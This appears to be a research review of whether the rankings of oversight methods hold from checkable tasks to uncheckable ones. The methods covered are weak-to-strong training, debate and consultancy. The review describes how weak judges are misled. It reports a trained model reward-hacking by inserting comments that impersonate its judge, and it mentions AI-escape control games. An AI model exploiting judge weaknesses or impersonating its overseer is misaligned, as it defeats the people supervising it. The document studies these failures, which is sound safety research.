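Some of the researchers behind an influential comparison of oversight methods expect part of its ranking to change, and they say which methods will be affected and why. They had not tested this conjecture. Their experiment with AlexNet and newer vision models avoided the leak, but it could not compare the two methods because those models can't be prompted. The conjecture could be tested on a checkable task, using questions that have gold labels but resemble nothing in the student's training text. If prompting kept its place in the ranking on those questions, this particular worry would be much weaker.

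The other difference, imitation saliency, is how easily a student can copy its supervisor. A model trained on vast amounts of human text will be very good at predicting what people would say. When it learns from human labels, it may therefore predict what the labeller would say, mistakes included. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no comparable training in predicting their supervisors, which were small language models. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did.

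To make copying trivial, the researchers added a line to every prompt stating the weak supervisor's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 for plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 (± 0.108) for the confidence loss. The confidence loss's lead therefore shrank from about 0.6 to 0.044, well within the uncertainty. A developer who chose it for its large lead in the ordinary tests would have gained almost nothing. The experiment is deliberately extreme, since real questions don't include the labeller's opinion, and no one knows how close future models will come to this extreme.

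### Gaps and irrelevant advantages

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem, because nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes it from the easier case where a tester has a criterion, which is an independent measure of what the test is supposed to predict. For example, an employer may test applicants with wooden blocks to predict how well they will do a job, and can later compare the scores with their job performance. When no criterion is fully adequate, the tester has to show that the scores reflect the underlying quality, or construct, that the test is said to measure. The degree to which they do is called construct validity.

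Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.5 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone calls it a test of anxiety, there are rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The researcher then has to work out what else should be true if the test measures anxiety. For instance, scores should track friends' ratings of tenseness and be unrelated to career goals.

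*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct also affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam penalises slow readers, or too easy, as when a sight-reading test uses music that some candidates have already practised.

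PGR has both faults if we read it as a measure of how well a method would supervise uncheckable work. It is certainly narrow. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into roughly balanced two-way classification tasks and measured accuracy. For chat replies, they measured how well a reward model predicted people's preferences. They did not use the reward model for its purpose, which is to train another model to score highly on it, and they list that step as future work. They also assume that the strong model is not already deceiving its developers, so a method that handled deception well would get no credit for it in these tests.

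Pretraining leakage is a clear case of irrelevant easiness, since the student model has already seen similar tasks in training. An equal split between positive and negative answers is a less obvious case. The confidence loss decides which predictions to reinforce by setting a threshold that puts exactly half of each batch on either side. This is sensible when half the answers are positive. If the task is to find back doors in computer programs, the true proportion might be one in a thousand, and nobody would know it. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing made little difference in most cases but a significant difference in a few. For uneven data, they suggest estimating the proportions from the weak supervisor's predictions, which would work badly if the supervisor consistently missed one kind of case.

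These two advantages probably don't cancel out of the ranking, because leakage should favour prompting and a known split favours the confidence loss.

### What the oversight datasets measure

Researchers can test part of a construct-validity claim with correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should tend to agree (convergent validity), and should agree more with each other than with tests of other things (discriminant validity).

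Ren, Basart and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They included two datasets common in oversight experiments: QuALITY, a reading test on long stories, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed partly for such experiments. They scored the capability of 26 chat models by each model's position on the single dimension along which their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks varied most. GPQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with capability and 0.77 with training compute. For QuALITY, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.92. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the oversight datasets looked like further capability tests.

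Ren and colleagues also say that many scalable oversight methods tend to be relabeled general capability improvements. Their correlations don't establish this, because they come from comparing different models, whereas oversight experiments usually keep the strong model the same. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction about the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are. Across language models it correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, but they accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers use it to compare techniques on one model. Likewise, a dataset such as GPQA may be a reasonable way to compare oversight methods even if it is a poor way to compare the safety of models.

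Accuracy can still mislead as a measure of oversight. A method can raise it by giving the strong model more time to think, without making the supervisor any better at spotting wrong answers. Either improvement raises the score on tasks with an answer key, but a developer who has to decide whether to believe the model on an uncheckable task needs a supervisor that is better at spotting wrong answers.

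The way a test is scored also affects which models do well on it. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on their benchmarks and compared the rankings from 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping those with too little spread between models or with formatting problems. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked the models quite differently. Sharing a format (multiple choice, a short answer matched to a key, or free text graded by a language model) predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others, a shared subject no longer predicted higher agreement.

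Moving from a proxy to an uncheckable target often involves this same change of format, from answers that match a key to free text that someone has to judge. Desai and colleagues ranked models, so their result doesn't show that the ranking of oversight methods would change. They also caution that weak agreement may arise because safety concepts have several distinct parts, rather than because the benchmarks are badly made. But the models' order changed with the format, even though one might expect their large differences in general ability to keep it fairly stable.

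Oversight researchers who borrow a benchmark often get little help from its makers in judging what it measures. Bean and colleagues found that 53% of the articles they reviewed gave evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as they often were for alignment benchmarks. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately in their judgements, so small differences in these percentages mean little.

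### Extrapolation in other sciences

A natural reply is that every applied science extrapolates. Engineers test scale models, and doctors prescribe drugs to patients who differ from the volunteers in the trial. On this view, a mismatch between the test and the real case is not enough to discredit a result.

Engineers and doctors, however, usually find out how a design or treatment works in practice, for instance from a test flight or a patient's side effects. If a test ranks two designs wrongly, people have a fair chance of discovering the error and changing the test. Bowkis and colleagues credit this kind of correction for much of the progress of science. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity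 in 1905. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where it is harder to verify a hypothesis with confidence. In alignment, Bowkis and colleagues fear that feedback might come too late, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the mistake.

Some feedback exists, and the reply is stronger where mistakes do little harm and eventually become visible. Burns and colleagues propose that methods should prove incidentally useful on current models, for instance by getting GPT-4 to follow instructions well with supervision only from a GPT-3-level model, but they say this would be far from sufficient for superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes work that raises a measurable number from conceptual research, which is checked mainly by people thinking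 about it. Carlsmith considers this a comparatively weak form of evaluation, but expects automated empirical research to help improve the ways of evaluating everything else. A wrong ranking is therefore more likely to be discovered if the target is experimental work than if it is conceptual.

Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer is a better precedent than bridges, because nobody ever had the equivalent of a gold label for temperature. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. The height of a column of mercury roughly agreed with touch, and observers agreed more closely about the mercury than about how hot something felt. Measuring with mercury also revealed regularities that touch was too imprecise to detect, such as the constant melting point of a given material. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands with heat. The thermometer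 became more trustworthy than the human judgement people had first checked it against.

Thermometers earned trust by agreeing with touch, melting points and gas pressure, each of which could have contradicted them independently. Oversight methods might earn trust the same way on tasks that have no answer key. But these methods often rely on the same strong model and the same kind of human judge, so when two of them agree about an answer no one can check, they may both be making the same mistake.

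## Weak-to-strong training methods compared across tasks

Researchers can already test whether methods rank in the same order on different checkable tasks. Weak-to-strong training is a good place to start, because the experiments are inexpensive and several groups have tried the same few methods on language questions, images and people's preferences between replies.

### Plain training in three settings

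Burns and colleagues tested models related to GPT-4 on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The models' pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

On the language datasets, plain training on the weak labels recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the student was vastly larger than its supervisor, and often more than 50% for the largest students. On chess, it could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, but it recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, and the share recovered fell as the student grew. On preferences, it usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

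The student beat its supervisor in nearly every combination. This does not show that training improved the student, because performance gap recovered (PGR) does not compare it with the same model before training. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

### Three attempts to improve on plain training

The confidence loss has a simple formula. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability that the answer is yes, w the supervisor's probability, and h the student's own prediction hardened to 0 or 1. The student then minimises

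L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

where CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as f moves away from the target. This is equivalent to training the student towards a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards yes, so h is 1. Plain training (α = 0) pulls the student towards 0.3, which means no. With α at 0.5 the target is 0.65, and at 0.75 it is 0.825, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

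The confidence loss should help when the student is usually right where it disagrees with its supervisor, and hurt when it is usually wrong. The results on language tasks fit this. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students it did slightly worse than plain training. It improved results on most of the 22 datasets, even though Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods on only eight, which is some evidence that its benefits carry over to other tasks.

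Bootstrapping splits a large jump in ability into smaller ones. The weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, that model labels fresh data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. On chess, bootstrapping with two intermediate models raised PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preferences. The proposed explanation is that bootstrapping helps when plain training works better across small gaps than large ones, which was true only of chess. That makes sense, but a developer can't check whether this condition holds on an uncheckable task, because PGR can't be measured there.

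In generative fine-tuning, the student learns to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the preference data before it trains on the weak labels. This first step doesn't show which replies people preferred, and is meant to make the relevant concepts easier to draw out. It raised PGR on the preference task by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra step. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student help that a real superhuman model would not get.

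| Method | 22 language datasets | Chess puzzles | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Often above 50% PGR for the largest students | From near zero to above 40% | About 10% |
| Confidence loss | Median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap; slightly worse than plain for small students | No result reported | No result reported |
| Bootstrapping | Small gains in preliminary tests | Clear gains, especially for large students | No gain in preliminary tests |
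| Generative fine-tuning | No result reported | No result reported | Gain of 10 to 20 points |

This table doesn't prove that the order of the methods changes between tasks. A different method did best in each column, but some cells are empty. To see whether two methods swap places, we need scores for both on at least two tasks, and of the six possible pairs, only plain training and bootstrapping have them. Bootstrapping was well ahead on chess, slightly ahead on language and level on preferences, so the order of that pair did not reverse. We can't tell whether the confidence loss would have beaten generative fine-tuning on preferences, because the two were never scored on the same task.

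The empty cells also reflect differences between the tasks. Bootstrapping was tested fully on chess because plain training had struggled there when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The confidence loss relies on a threshold that makes sense for questions with two possible answers, but the answer to a chess puzzle is a move.

In these experiments, the ranking changes most clearly within the language tasks, where the confidence loss overtakes plain training as the student gets larger. One of the discarded methods trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. On both language tasks and chess, this helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

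### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion). The group scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Four of the 25 datasets were too easy to be informative, and PGR was positive on all of the other 21.

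The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. A paired t-test of whether the average gain differs from zero gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the gains by size, gave p = 0.079. EleutherAI calls this weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset.

The count of wins looks stronger than that. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more wins out of 21 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Both of EleutherAI's tests depend on the size of each difference, so their weaker results imply that the five losses tended to be larger than the wins. A developer who adopted the confidence loss on this evidence would probably get a small improvement but might get a larger drop in performance.

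The other changes mostly failed to help. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. Two other loss functions did no better than plain training. EleutherAI also trained probes on the strong model's activations and used them to replace the student, to filter out suspect labels or to write new ones. The probes did poorly overall but beat the ordinary student on some datasets.

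These results are consistent with OpenAI's original experiments, where the confidence loss also made little difference for models of roughly these sizes. But EleutherAI concluded from the inconsistency across tasks and model sizes that people supervising a superhuman model would need a "validation set", meaning some source of correct answers more reliable than ordinary human labels. If EleutherAI is right, a developer can't trust a method on a new task based only on its record on other tasks, and would have no validation set for testing it on a task no one can check.

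### Reversals on language, preferences and images

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) compared six existing methods on three language datasets: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (reading questions that need common sense). The methods were plain training, the confidence loss and four other losses. The student was always a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and its supervisor was either GPT-2 or a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters.

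With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss was the best of the six on SciQ, with 82.2% accuracy and a PGR of 61%. On BoolQ it came fifth, with 62.2% accuracy against the supervisor's 64.9%, which gives a PGR of −11%. A developer who chose the confidence loss for its SciQ result would have scored 4.1 points lower on BoolQ than with the best of the six, and 3.7 points lower than with plain training.

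On average, a method's rank on one dataset did not predict its rank on another. Across six comparisons between datasets, three for each supervisor, the rank correlations ranged from −0.54 to 0.49 and averaged −0.02, about what random rankings would produce. Every method except plain training came first at least once. Some of this variation is probably noise, since all six methods scored within 1.5 points of each other on SciQ with the stronger supervisor. But noise is much less likely to explain why one method gained 17 points over its supervisor on one dataset and fell nearly 3 points below it on another.

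A change in ranking can also make little difference to performance. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested five losses on two datasets of preferences between replies, with six pairs of models on each. The confidence loss did worse than plain training for five of the six pairs on CAI-Harmless and better for all six on HH-RLHF. So did reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the student's and supervisor's predictions in the penalty. Averaged over the model pairs, plain training ranked third on CAI-Harmless and last on HH-RLHF, the top two methods changed places, and the rank correlation between the datasets was 0.5. A developer who picked the winner on either dataset and used it on the other would have lost less than 0.3 points on average, because the top two methods both combine ordinary and reverse cross-entropy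 and score about the same.

The largest reversal is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies supervisors that label unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. On ImageNet, where the supervisor had trained on similar pictures, the confidence loss beat bootstrapping by 2.5 points. But it did worse than bootstrapping on all three datasets where the material had changed: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from different times. On text, the confidence loss did worse than plain training in six of seven comparisons.

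Jeon and colleagues also tested a Bayesian method for combining several weak supervisors. It came last in all seven text comparisons, each time scoring below a single weak supervisor. In one of them, it scored 59% and plain training scored 71%. On the preference tasks, which trained a model to write replies that people would prefer and used GPT-4o as the judge, the method beat plain training in all three comparisons, but by at most 1.3 points. Someone who chose it based on the preference results could have lost 12 points on text. They could not run the confidence loss or bootstrapping on the preference tasks because neither fitted the form of the task, so their comparison is also incomplete.

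### New methods and their inventors

In most of these studies, the method that keeps its rank across tasks is the researchers' own. Lang and colleagues proposed training the student on its own answers to questions it probably knows and on weak labels for the rest. Their method came first in all six of their comparisons, but unlike the others, it used gold labels from other datasets to learn to recognise what the student knows. Xu and colleagues' loss beat plain training on all twelve combinations of model pair and dataset. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) introduced a method for image models that beat the best existing one on five of six image datasets, with margins across all six ranging from −0.2 to 10.1 points.

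Inventors have a strong incentive to keep adjusting their own method until it wins, and these studies don't compare the new methods with each other. Some of the methods may still be better everywhere, but results from other researchers are a fairer test. Other researchers have tested the confidence loss more than any other method, and the table shows how often it beat plain training in their experiments.

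| Study | Task | Confidence loss ahead of plain training |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Language datasets | 16 of 21 |
| Lang and colleagues | Three language datasets, two supervisors | 4 of 6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Preferences, CAI-Harmless | 1 of 6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Preferences, HH-RLHF | 6 of 6 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Images | 3 of 4 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Text | 1 of 7 |

That makes 31 wins in 50 comparisons, or 15 in 29 without EleutherAI's. These totals are only a rough guide, because the comparisons aren't independent and many of the differences are tiny. The rows matter more. Within a row, the same method often wins nearly every comparison, but the winner changes from one row to the next. A researcher with only one of these datasets could become quite confident about which method is better and be wrong about the next dataset.

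A reasonable defence of the original result is that its large gains came with a GPT-4-sized student and a tiny supervisor, and none of the later studies used so large a student. The confidence loss may well consistently outperform the other methods when the gap is that wide, and safety researchers care most about wide gaps. But a developer would have to know that the gap was wide enough. The ratio of training compute gives some idea of the gap between two language models, but there is no such ratio for a person supervising a model.

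### How far the basic effect extends

Students outperform their supervisors much more reliably than any modified method outperforms plain training. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) tested whether students outperform their supervisors on tasks closer to alignment work, using small models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 generation. A student trained on weak labels recognised unsafe prompts more accurately than its supervisor (75.0% against 72.5%). Students also wrote less toxic text than their supervisors and were better at judging whether a privacy policy excerpt was relevant to a question.

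Ye and colleagues report figures for an improved method only on the safety task, so their study can't show whether methods rank the same way across tasks. The figures do show a problem with ranking methods by PGR. The improved method pooled the votes of several weak supervisors, which raised the student's accuracy from 0.750 to 0.754. PGR fell from 0.181 to 0.174, because voting raised the supervisors' own accuracy by more, from 0.725 to 0.731. Voting therefore ranks above plain training by accuracy but below it by PGR, on the same task with the same models. A developer who wants the most accurate student should compare methods by accuracy here.

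Students trained with each study's basic recipe beat their supervisors in 43 of 44 cases: on all 21 of EleutherAI's informative datasets, in all six of Lang and colleagues' comparisons, on all three of Ye and colleagues' tasks, and in 13 of Jeon and colleagues' 14 main comparisons.

The one failure among the 44 was on the satellite images, which were unfamiliar to the supervisor. In a separate experiment, Jeon and colleagues trained the supervisor on clean ImageNet pictures and had it label pictures with 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds. This is worrying for uncheckable tasks, because people asked to supervise work beyond their understanding will often be labelling unfamiliar material.

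A stronger model can also lose ability by imitating a weaker one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam to match the word-by-word predictions of a smaller model that scored 51.3%. Its score fell to about 50%. They also tried transferring only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the smaller model, which they measured by comparing its predictions before and after that training. This raised the stronger model's score to 63.1%. Copying the smaller model's final behaviour had passed on its limitations along with its useful training.

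Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to mathematics, logic puzzles, code and visual tool use in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. A program checks the student's answers, and the weak teacher is used only to strengthen the parts of each update that lie along the direction in which training had moved the teacher. They report better results than imitation or reinforcement learning alone. The optimistic view needs this sort of consistency across tasks, but the method requires a program that can recognise a correct answer, so nobody can run it on an uncheckable task.

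These experiments give developers fair grounds to expect that, on a task no one can check, a strong student will outperform its supervisor, as long as the supervisor is labelling familiar material and the student isn't already better at the task. They give much weaker grounds for choosing one training method over another, because the ranking of methods often changed between datasets that all had answer keys, sometimes between two sets of reading questions.

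## Debate, consultancy and direct judging compared across tasks

Weak-to-strong training does not change the supervisor and depends on the student outperforming it. Debate and competing methods are instead meant to improve the supervisor's judgments by having a stronger AI system give it arguments.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, while in consultancy, one system argues for a single answer and the judge asks it questions. Researchers usually assign the consultant its side, so that it defends the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct. In open debate, one debater chooses its answer and the opponent defends the other. The baseline for all of these is direct judging, where the judge answers without help.

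### From one reading test to nine tasks

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a reading test on long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one turn and then for two, but neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in 2023. Debate helped their judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when the debaters were GPT-4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many errors in their human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters for both human and AI judges.

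Khan's judges could not read the story, only quotations from it that a program had verified. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that these quotations seem to have helped more than the arguments did. They compared the methods on nine tasks, with 128 two-choice questions from each, to find out whether debate also helps when the judge lacks skill rather than information.

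In three of the tasks, the debaters can read and quote a text that is hidden from the judge. These are a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, a version of the science test GPQA in which debaters see an expert's explanation of the answer, and QuALITY. In the other six, nothing is hidden from the judge. Five of these cover general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA without the explanation, and the sixth uses questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and consultant throughout. It also served as a judge, as did three weaker models, but only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images.

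Debate beat consultancy on every task, though the main text and appendix differ on whether the difference was statistically significant on the image questions. Whether debate beat direct judging depended on the kind of task and on the judge.

| Judge | Debate against direct judging, text hidden from judge | Debate against direct judging, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
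| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, debate and direct judging did not differ significantly. On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read that text, so debate only partly made up for the missing information.

Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks, so a developer choosing between the two would have picked debate whichever task they tested. Whether debate beat direct judging depended on what kind of advantage the debaters had over the judge. A developer who compared those two methods on QuALITY would have expected a clear gain from debate, but on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it.

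To use these results for an uncheckable task, a developer has to work out whether the judge lacks information or skill. Suppose an AI agent has run a thousand experiments and nobody has read the records. Debaters could quote the important lines, and the judge could confirm that the quotations are genuine, much as in QuALITY. But if the judge has read everything and still can't tell whether the agent's conclusion follows, the judge lacks skill, and the tasks with nothing hidden are a better guide. In many real tasks, the judge probably lacks both.

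Tasks with nothing hidden from the judge also differ from each other. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. On the logic puzzles, 11 of 12 mistakes came from the judge's faulty logic, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. On the questions about misconceptions, 6 of 12 mistakes involved an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. A judge with better logic would avoid most of the mistakes on the puzzles but few of those on the misconception questions.

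### A consultant who is wrong half the time

The stable result may partly reflect how the researchers set up consultancy. If a judge believes the consultant with probability q, whichever side it is on, the judge's accuracy is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

A debate always includes a case for the right answer, whereas a consultant argues for it only half the time. An extremely persuasive consultant therefore reduces the judge's accuracy to chance, however much the consultant knows. Consultancy has this handicap on every task, which would make debate's ranking above consultancy look stable across tasks. Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

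In the open versions of debate and consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for instead of being assigned one that may be wrong. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of image questions. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy, the most stable result in the study, therefore disappeared or reversed when the AI could choose its side.

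Open debate was much better than open consultancy at revealing the AI's mistakes, but did somewhat worse when the AI was right. Their ranking therefore depends on how often the AI is right. As an invented example, suppose the judge's accuracy under open consultancy is 95% when the AI is right and 15% when it is wrong, and under open debate 85% and 45%. If the AI is right on 88% of questions, overall accuracy is about 85% under open consultancy and 80% under open debate. If the AI is right on only 60%, the figures are 63% and 69%. The two methods tie when the AI is right 75% of the time, and on an uncheckable task nobody can calculate how often it is right.

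### Scoring the incentive to be honest

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experiments that measure judge accuracy do not generalize from debate to other methods. To score consultancy this way, a researcher has to assume how the consultant picks its side. If the side is assigned at random, consultancy is a weak baseline to compare debate against. If today's models choose the side, the result depends on how honest they are, and future models may not be as honest.

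An extreme case is OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score better than many methods with a weak judge, even though it provides no oversight.

They propose measuring how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. The researcher runs the method twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

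ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0 and the AI has no incentive to be honest. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript in both runs, so the probabilities add up to 1 and ASD measures the same thing as the judge's score.

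Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared the methods on 100 mathematics questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their score, based on squared errors, equals twice the difference between p(true) and p(false). Four variants of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. Direct judging scored 1.24, and hearing one argument without asking questions scored 1.23. Four variants of consultancy, in which the judge questions the consultant, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so questioning made this judge much easier to mislead.

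ASD makes comparisons between methods fairer, but computing it requires knowing which answer is true. It also assumes that a model told to defend a false answer argues as a truly deceptive system would. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods may do well in their tests only because the domain has known answers.

### Newer comparisons

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with open consultancy, the stronger rival. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees, so neither has to defend something it believes is false. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect, and a developer could use that label as a reward in training. The comparison uses 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising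 correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debate's gain over open consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
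| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The result varied widely among five pairs of models on the same programming problems. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss pair. The judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic present. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

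They recommend auditing the critic and judge on the intended task before relying on debate. If the task is uncheckable, a developer can't measure whether the critic is more accurate, because that requires gold labels. But the developer can still read the transcripts to see whether the judge works through the problem or merely repeats the critic. This would at least help identify some situations where debate is unlikely to be useful.

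Better labels may not produce a better model, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to win the approval of a weaker judge, using the correct answers only to measure the results. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the model trained without an opponent and at 74.7% when it trained with a critic trained to oppose it. Training on the correct answers instead gave 77.3%.

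They describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) is about 0.45. They measure the gap from the rival method's score, whereas Burns and colleagues measured it from the weak supervisor's. Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, debate recovers about 75% of the gap and the rival about 56%, so figures for performance gap recovered (PGR) from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

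The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without an opponent, the model increasingly inserted comments impersonating the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Comparing peak accuracy therefore probably understates debate's advantage for a developer who has no gold labels and so can't tell when to stop training.

The ranking of debate variants also depended on the judge. A rebuttal to the critic made no difference with the standard judge in preliminary tests, but it helped once the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to 50 words. Without a word limit on the critic, its long critiques won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits extend to domains without verifiable answers, where a judge may find it harder to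 tell sound reasoning from the merely persuasive.

Debate can also do worse than a cooperative method. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two AI consultants who disagree look for the specific point at issue and may change their positions. On three sets of expert questions, judges were 62.1% accurate with this method and 49.2% accurate with debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Researchers can choose models for which this is roughly true, but a developer may need oversight to find out whether a model is honest.

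In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) appear to rank four oversight methods. They estimated how often trusted models could oversee a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, which Elasky and colleagues cite as the highest success rate among the protocols tested. The rate was 13.5% in Mafia, where a group tries to identify a secret enemy, 10.0% in a search for back doors in code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt to stop an AI from escaping.

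However, each protocol is a different game. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, as Engels and colleagues point out, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely above chance. Because each method was tested on only one task, no analysis can separate how good the method is from how easy its task is. Even within debate, stronger judges did better on three question sets, but judge strength made little difference on the yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.

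### Human and AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to assess thousands of debates, so most of these experiments use weak models in place of people. If people will judge the target task, the ranking has to survive a change of judge as well as a change of task. (This matters less to a developer who plans to use an older model as the judge.)

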